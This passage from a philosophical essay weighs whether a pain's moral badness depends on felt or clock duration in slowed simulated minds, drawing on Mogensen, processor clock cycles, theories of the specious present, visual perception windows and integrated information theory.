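Mogensen doesn't think this reaction should settle the question. He mainly goes through the theories of felt duration and asks whether what they describe could matter in itself. If time feels slow because thoughts are racing, he can't see why that alone should make a burn worse. Racing thoughts might make someone more frightened or focus her attention on the burn, but then they would make the pain more intense, which is separate from how long it feels.

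*The Subject in Subjective Time* replies that we imagine the wrong thoughts when we consider this. If someone's passing thoughts speed up, her mind seems to race, but if some more basic part of her thinking speeds up, the world seems to slow down. The thesis holds that this basic part belongs to the person who has the pain, so speeding it up changes how much happens to her. It supports this with an arcade game in which a player lives through decades in a few minutes. Those decades seem to matter to her life much more than a few minutes of an ordinary game, and more than a few minutes after which she falsely remembers decades. But the thesis admits that it is hard to say why, since at each moment the player feels no more than she would in an ordinary game.

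Mogensen considers two reasons why more frames might make a pain worse. The first is that we may be unconscious between frames, so that more frames fill more clock time with pain. The pain is then worse because it lasts longer by the clock. The second is that more frames may let a person feel brief peaks that would otherwise average out. These peaks matter if badness grows faster than intensity. If badness grows with the square of intensity, for example, a moment at intensity 9 and a moment at intensity 1 have a total badness of 82, whereas two moments at the average intensity of 5 have a total of 50. Neither reason shows that felt length matters in itself. The second also doesn't apply to a uniformly slowed mind, which averages over the same stretch of its own processing as before.

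These arguments weaken the case for felt duration, but they do less to support clock duration. In Mogensen's example, the racing thoughts speed up relative to the burn, whereas in a closed simulation the thoughts and the burn slow down together. He also objects to measuring a pain by the number of separate experiences in it, because a continuous experience might count as only one, and eight hours of pain would then be no worse than a second. That objection doesn't apply to measuring the pain by the simulated clock. The original and her slowed copy can share such a clock, but a person and a bee can't, so this measure doesn't help with comparisons between species.

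In his forum post, Mogensen puts the probability that differences in the subjective rate of experience matter morally across the animal kingdom at 10 to 30 per cent, and calls his view unstable. Jason Schukraft, who studied the question for Rethink Priorities, had put it at 70 per cent. Mogensen is as willing as Schukraft to believe that the rates differ, but he doubts that the difference matters morally.

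Schukraft argues by analogy with intensity. If two people receive the same electric shock and one feels it more intensely, what matters is how bad it feels, so it's unclear why duration should be any different. Mogensen replies that the analogy supports measuring the sensation instead of its cause. If someone touches a hot stove, what matters is how long the burning feeling lasts, not how long her hand was on the stove, and we can time the feeling with a clock. This is a good reply for people at ordinary speed, but for someone running at half speed in a closed simulation, the feeling might last 20 seconds on a clock outside the simulation and 10 on one inside it. The analogy gives no reason to prefer either figure.

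## Slowing every step or lengthening the pauses between steps

Timing a slowed pain with a clock outside the simulation assumes that the pain fills the time measured, which may not be true in a computer. A processor works in steps, each started by a tick of a regular signal called its clock. At each tick, transistors switch and voltages settle, and then nothing changes until the next tick. Lowering the clock rate lengthens the pause between steps, but the switching takes as long as before. To slow the whole process uniformly, an engineer would have to slow the switching too.

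Suppose a processor switches for 1 ns (a billionth of a second) in every 2 ns and simulates the three-tone phrase in 450 ms. An operator then lowers the clock rate so that the processor switches for 1 ns in every 1000 ns and holds the state of the simulation in memory the rest of the time. The table compares this with a uniform slowdown by the same factor, k = 500.

| | Original | Every step slowed | Pauses lengthened |
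|---|---|---|---|
| Switching in each cycle | 1 ns | 500 ns | 1 ns |
| Waiting in each cycle | 1 ns | 500 ns | 999 ns |
| Length of the phrase | 450 ms | 225 s | 225 s |
| Switching during the phrase | 225 ms | 112.5 s | 225 ms |
| Waiting during the phrase | 225 ms | 112.5 s | almost 224.8 s |

Both slow machines go through the same 225 million steps, starting one every 1000 ns. A record of when each step began would be the same for both, so lengthening the pauses slows the computation uniformly. It doesn't slow the hardware uniformly, because the share of time spent waiting rises from half to 99.9 per cent.

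The thought experiments about simulated minds mostly involve lengthened pauses, whether or not their authors intended this. Mogensen imagines varying the speed of Simone's simulation by adjusting the hardware's clock speed. A reader of his forum post, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, pointed out that this changes the delay between signals but hardly affects how fast they travel. The reader thinks the length of the delay doesn't matter morally, just as it doesn't matter how long someone spends unconscious. If an anaesthetic lasts an hour longer than planned, the patient hasn't suffered for an extra hour.

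The comparison works only if nobody experiences anything during the delay. Mogensen assumes that Simone's experiences last longer on the slower runs, though he grants in an endnote that someone might reject this if experience comes in short bursts with unconsciousness in between.

### Held states and lapsed states

One long pause is easier to think about than 225 million short ones, so suppose the operator stops the simulation for an hour halfway through the second tone. She can stop the clock and leave the power on, which preserves the voltages encoding the listener's state. Or she can copy the state to a disk, cut the power and reload the state an hour later. With the second method, no circuit is in the listener's state during the hour, although the disk records which state to restore. Either way, the listener continues from the same point and does not notice the pause.

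Whether she hears anything during the hour depends on what realizes her experience.

| What realizes the experience | Clock stopped, state held | Power cut, state lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the hardware, for as long as it lasts | She hears the tone for an extra hour | She hears nothing for an hour |
| Changes in the hardware, while they happen | She hears nothing for an hour | She hears nothing for an hour |
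| The whole series of steps, however far apart | One experience with an hour's pause in its realizer | One experience with an hour's pause in its realizer |

The first view implies, disturbingly, that if the program crashes while the listener has toothache, and the machine sits frozen for a year with its power on, she is in pain for a year. Computers routinely run several programs by switching between them, so one processor could simulate two listeners in alternation, keeping each one's state in memory while it works on the other's. The first view then implies, more strangely still, that both are conscious throughout, and that at any moment idle memory cells realize one listener's experience.

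Philosophers who think, like O'Shaughnessy, that experience constantly renews itself would reject this view. Dainton too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a sense that a phenomenal quality is "being continuously renewed". A defender might answer that a held state isn't quite static, because the cells of ordinary computer memory leak charge and a circuit recharges them many times a second. But this only restores each cell to its old value, and no part of the simulated brain affects any other while it happens, so it doesn't seem to be the kind of renewal that O'Shaughnessy and Dainton had in mind.

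On the second view, the listener was conscious for at most half of the time even at the original speed. Her stream already had a gap every 2 ns, and lowering the clock rate widens those gaps.

On the third view, experience is like a game of chess played by post. The players are still in the middle of a game while the letters travel, even though neither is moving a piece. A slower postal service makes the game last longer but doesn't change which game they play.

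### Can a stream of experience have gaps?

This matters most for extensionalists, because they hold that the experience of the phrase is spread over the time in which the pauses occur. If the pauses contain no experience, co-consciousness has to join experiences on either side of a gap.

A pause between steps differs from a silence that the listener hears. In Foster's example of the scale, the listener's first experience includes two units of silence before the note C, and that heard silence takes up part of her specious present. A pause between the steps of a simulation adds no simulated silence. If the simulated listener heard each pause as silence, the tones would sound like a crackle and she would report it, but she reports smooth tones.

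Foster's overlap argument permits gaps of this kind. It requires neighbouring experiences to share a part, and that part can contain a gap. His further claim, that an experience extends over a period matching the period it presents, is harder to reconcile with gaps. Evenly spaced waits of 999 ns preserve the proportions of the phrase. A single pause of an hour between the first and second tones wouldn't, because the experience would then contain an hour that corresponds to nothing in the phrase. Foster would have to say either that the listener doesn't hear the first tone give way to the second, or that the matching ignores time in which she experiences nothing.

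Dainton's work gives reasons both for and against thinking that a stream of consciousness can have gaps. Co-consciousness is a kind of togetherness, and it doesn't obviously require experiences to be adjacent in time. But in work from 2014 he argues that streams of consciousness are "essentially extended continua" whose smallest parts have some duration, and a stream that stops and starts every 2 ns isn't a continuum.

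Phillips could reply that the waits are too short to interrupt anything. If the smallest part of a stream lasts 30 ms, the time people need to notice a succession, then realizing one takes 15 million cycles. The waits then fall inside the smallest experiences, and no experience ends when a wait begins. He could say that the listener is still hearing the phrase during a wait, just as a runner is still running when neither foot touches the ground.

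This reply has difficulty with a single long pause. A runner who sits down for an hour isn't running during that hour. Yet 225 million waits of 999 ns add up to almost the same time as one pause of 225 seconds. Anyone who thinks that the short waits leave the listener's experience whole but the long pause breaks it has to explain why the distribution of the waiting matters when its total doesn't. The obvious explanation is that a short wait is negligible compared with the process it interrupts, but this sets no sharp limit on how long such a wait can be.

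If the extensionalist instead accepts real gaps, she weakens the main reason for believing in an extended stream, which is how experience seems. Experience seems continuous, and if it can seem that way despite having many gaps, its seeming extended is weaker evidence that it is. Chuard already uses people's inability to detect small gaps to explain why experience seems to flow. Phillips has a more specific problem, since he holds that experience can't systematically mislead people about its own temporal structure. Michael Tye has no such commitment. Mogensen reports that, for Tye, an experience of something uninterrupted can itself have interruptions, just as an experience of something red needn't be red.

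Dreamless sleep is a longer and more familiar gap. On most theories that base a person's identity on her stream of consciousness, she survives the night because her brain keeps its *capacity* for consciousness. According to *On the Bridge Problem*, an online essay, Johan Gustafsson (2011) drew on Dainton's overlap model to suggest that sleep may not break the continuity of experience. If eight hours without experience don't break it, a microsecond pause between steps wouldn't either.

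The paused computer is also a better case for continuity than sleep. By morning, a sleeper's brain has lost the traces of the last sound she heard before falling asleep, so that sound can't be part of how she hears the alarm. A computer paused between two tones still has every trace of the first when the second begins.

Gaps also complicate the idea that co-consciousness has a fixed reach. Suppose a law of nature limits it to half a second, and suppose the listener has experience only while the processor is switching. If the limit applies to all the time on the bench clock, the phrase is far too long for her at k = 500, whichever way the operator slowed the machine. If it applies only to the time filled by experience, the phrase is within the limit when the pauses are lengthened, because it contains 225 ms of experience, but over the limit when every step is slowed, because it then contains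 112.5 seconds. Someone who believes in a fixed reach can therefore agree that lengthening the pauses leaves the tune intact and still say that slowing every step would destroy it.

### Interrupting a single experience

Retentionalism doesn't require anything to span the gaps, because the state after a gap still represents the first tone as having just ended.

This works if the waits fall between experiences. But if one of Grush's perceptual estimates lasts 20 ms, it takes 10 million cycles, so almost all of the waits fall within estimates. The question is more pressing for Lee's atomism, on which experiences take time but have no briefer experiences as parts. If the operator pauses the machine for an hour when the process realizing one such experience is half complete, an extensionalist can say that the listener has heard the first half of something, but Lee can't. If the machine never restarts,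 it seems that she never had the experience. If it does restart, she had an experience whose realizer took more than an hour from start to finish, and nothing she had undergone before the pause was part of it.

If an experience has the same timing as its realizer, as Lee holds, we have to decide whether the pauses between steps are part of the realizer. A symphony with an interval lasts two hours if we count the interval and ninety minutes if we don't. That choice matters little for a symphony, but the same choice about a realizer could determine how long a pain lasts.

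Language models, the programs behind conversational systems such as ChatGPT, already work with such pauses, as Shanahan (2025) discusses in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each by a separate computation. An operator can suspend the process indefinitely between two tokens, or even partway through one, without affecting the text. A living brain can't be paused like this, because it has to keep up with events around it. Shanahan argues that nothing in a language model's design rules out a present that includes the just-past and the about-to-happen, because each computation takes in the conversation so far and predicts what comes next. The model's experience, if it had any, therefore needn't be what James called a glow-worm spark, lighting up one point at a time. Shanahan does compare it to a string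 of beads, each unlike its neighbours, since successive tokens needn't resemble each other as successive moments of an animal's life do. He offers all this as a way of talking about such systems and doubts that there is a hidden fact for it to get right. His argument about content is sound, and a retentionalist could adopt it for the paused listener, but it leaves open whether a pause interrupts one experience or separates two.

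### Windows in human vision

Human experience may have gaps too. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Herzog and colleagues with a stream of lines, in which offsets at 0 and 330 ms cancelled each other and a third at 490 ms did not combine with them.

The third offset helps distinguish fixed windows from a moving one. If the brain continuously combined whatever had occurred in the last 450 ms, then at 490 ms its window would reach back to 40 ms and include both the second and third offsets, so they should affect each other. They don't, which suggests that the windows are fixed. In a simulated viewer slowed by a factor of 500, each window would last 225 seconds and the third offset would come 80 seconds after the second, but she would describe the lines exactly as people do.

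Mogensen accepts this as evidence that the content of visual experience changes in jumps. Herzog and colleagues go further and write of "gaps in between these conscious percepts", but Mogensen thinks their results don't support this claim. Consciousness could work on a "sample and hold" principle, like a liquid crystal display, which keeps showing one image until the next replaces it. An old cathode-ray television also showed a series of separate images, but each spot on the screen flashed and faded before the beam returned, leaving darkness in between.

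Mogensen is right that the experiment can't distinguish these. It shows which lines the brain combined, and the brain could combine the same lines whether it held each percept for 450 ms or 5 ms. People couldn't report a gap either, since they wouldn't experience it. Even the windows are disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White's 2018 review found that the evidence as a whole doesn't consistently favour any particular length for a frame of experience. White also noted that nobody has explained how the brain sets the boundaries between frames, or how information passes from one to the next.

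If the gaps between percepts are real, a simulated person has gaps on two scales. The gaps between her percepts are part of the simulation and take many millions of steps, so they get longer whether the operator slows every step or lengthens the pauses between steps. Those pauses are part of how the hardware runs, and they also occur during her percepts.

### How much closing the gaps could add

Mogensen uses the possibility of gaps to ask how much worse a pain could become when time seems to slow down. Suppose each percept lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y. Pain then fills x out of every x + y milliseconds. If a person's percepts come faster and keep their length, the gaps shrink, and at most they disappear. The time filled with pain therefore grows by at most a factor of

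(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x.

If a 450 ms window contained 150 ms of experience and 300 ms without any, closing the gaps would triple the pain. Nobody knows the real values, but for closing the gaps to multiply the pain by a million, experience would have to fill only a millionth of waking life, or less than half a microsecond of each window. Mogensen concludes that this model does not support the idea that a pain is millions of times worse, second for second, in a digital mind that runs millions of times faster than ours.

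The bound depends on two conjectures, that the gaps exist and that percepts don't shorten as they become more frequent. Mogensen has no evidence for either. If percepts do shorten in proportion, pain fills the same share of the time as before.

The same arithmetic applies to the processor, if the listener is conscious only while it switches. At the original speed x and y are both 1 ns, so closing the gaps could at most double her experience per second. At the lower clock rate y is 999 ns, so closing them could multiply it by up to 1000. A headache that lasts ten seconds at the original speed contains five seconds of pain. At the lower clock rate it lasts 83 minutes and still contains five seconds of pain. If the operator slows every step instead, the headache also lasts 83 minutes, but she is in pain for more than 41 of them. Someone who measures pain by the clock should therefore worry about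 slowing every step, but not about lowering the clock rate. The forum reader's view and Mogensen's could both be correct, provided that she experiences nothing during the waits.

Another reader asked what happens if the percepts have no duration. With x equal to zero, 1 + y/x is undefined, and the total time filled with pain is zero however many percepts there are. The reader suggested counting the percepts instead. On that measure the headache is equally bad in all three runs, because the number of percepts depends on the steps. Mogensen called the case interesting and compared it to possible events with probability zero, which cause trouble for otherwise plausible principles of choice.

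Counting doesn't help someone who thinks that every instant, including each instant of a wait, has its own state of mind. The reader who counted one state of mind for every smallest step of time later allowed that one could stretch an experience by adding *empty* frames, which contribute nothing. Whether a wait consists of empty frames or repeated full ones is the same question as the one about held states.

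### One experience, one interval

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory offers a way to answer this question from the physics of the system. It holds that a physical system is conscious if it has enough of the right kind of causal power over itself. The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) describes a quantity called φₛ, which measures how much we can learn from the current state of the whole system about its states one time step earlier and later, beyond what we can learn from its parts separately. A set of memory cells that each kept their own value would have a φₛ of zero, because each cell's past and future depend on that cell alone.

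The score, φₛ, depends on the length of a time step, which the theory doesn't fix in advance. For neurons, the step might be microseconds, seconds or minutes. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the step that counts is the one that gives the highest φₛ. The same rule selects the size of the units, which might be atoms or groups of neurons. Each experience then belongs to one such interval of the system's own activity.

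Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024), in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, apply this to the specious present. They assume that the interval for neurons is about 30 ms and model a row of seven units, each connected more strongly to its neighbour on one side than on the other. Incoming sounds pass along a delay line, so the seven units together hold a trace of the last 210 ms. The uneven connections give the causal relations among the units a direction, and on the theory, this direction is the feeling that time flows. The whole present exists in a single 30 ms state, as in retentionalism, but the model ties the content to a physical structure and measures the length of a felt moment by the number of smallest moments it includes. A row of fifteen units would be long enough for the three tones.

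The consequences for a uniformly slowed brain are fairly clear, though Comolatti and colleagues don't draw them. The score φₛ depends on how likely each state is to follow another. Slowing everything by a factor of k changes only when the states occur, so the slowed brain's score at a time step of kτ equals the original's at τ. If the original's score was highest at 30 ms, the slowed brain's is highest at 30k ms, so at k = 1000 each experience belongs to a state lasting 30 seconds. Because the fifteen units have the same causal relations as before and the theory doesn't refer to any fixed number of seconds, the listener hears the phrase with the same felt length.

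The effect of lengthening the pauses depends on which time scale has the highest score. Any step of one full cycle or more stretches by a factor of 500, as it would in a uniform slowdown. If the highest score comes from a step shorter than a cycle, within the nanosecond of switching, that step needn't stretch, and the two ways of slowing could produce different experiences in machines running the same program. A lower clock rate might even shift the highest score to another time scale and change the experience abruptly, without affecting the output. Chalmers would find this as hard to believe as his dancing qualia, but proponents of the theory don't accept that the program determines the experience. Tononi and Christof Koch argued in 2015 that a conventional computer would experience next to nothing even if it ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. The theory's implications for pauses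 therefore matter mainly for brain-like hardware, in which physical units affect one another as neurons do.

Hardware of that kind could have experiences during a wait. Comolatti and colleagues say that the system has a causal structure at every tick of physical time. They add that neurons change state much more slowly than this, so the structures at many successive ticks are practically identical, and so are the experiences. By the same reasoning, a brain-like chip that held its state for 999 ns would have the same experience throughout the wait, as long as the wait was part of the interval with the highest score. The forum reader's comparison with unconsciousness would then fail, and the headache would last the full 83 minutes.
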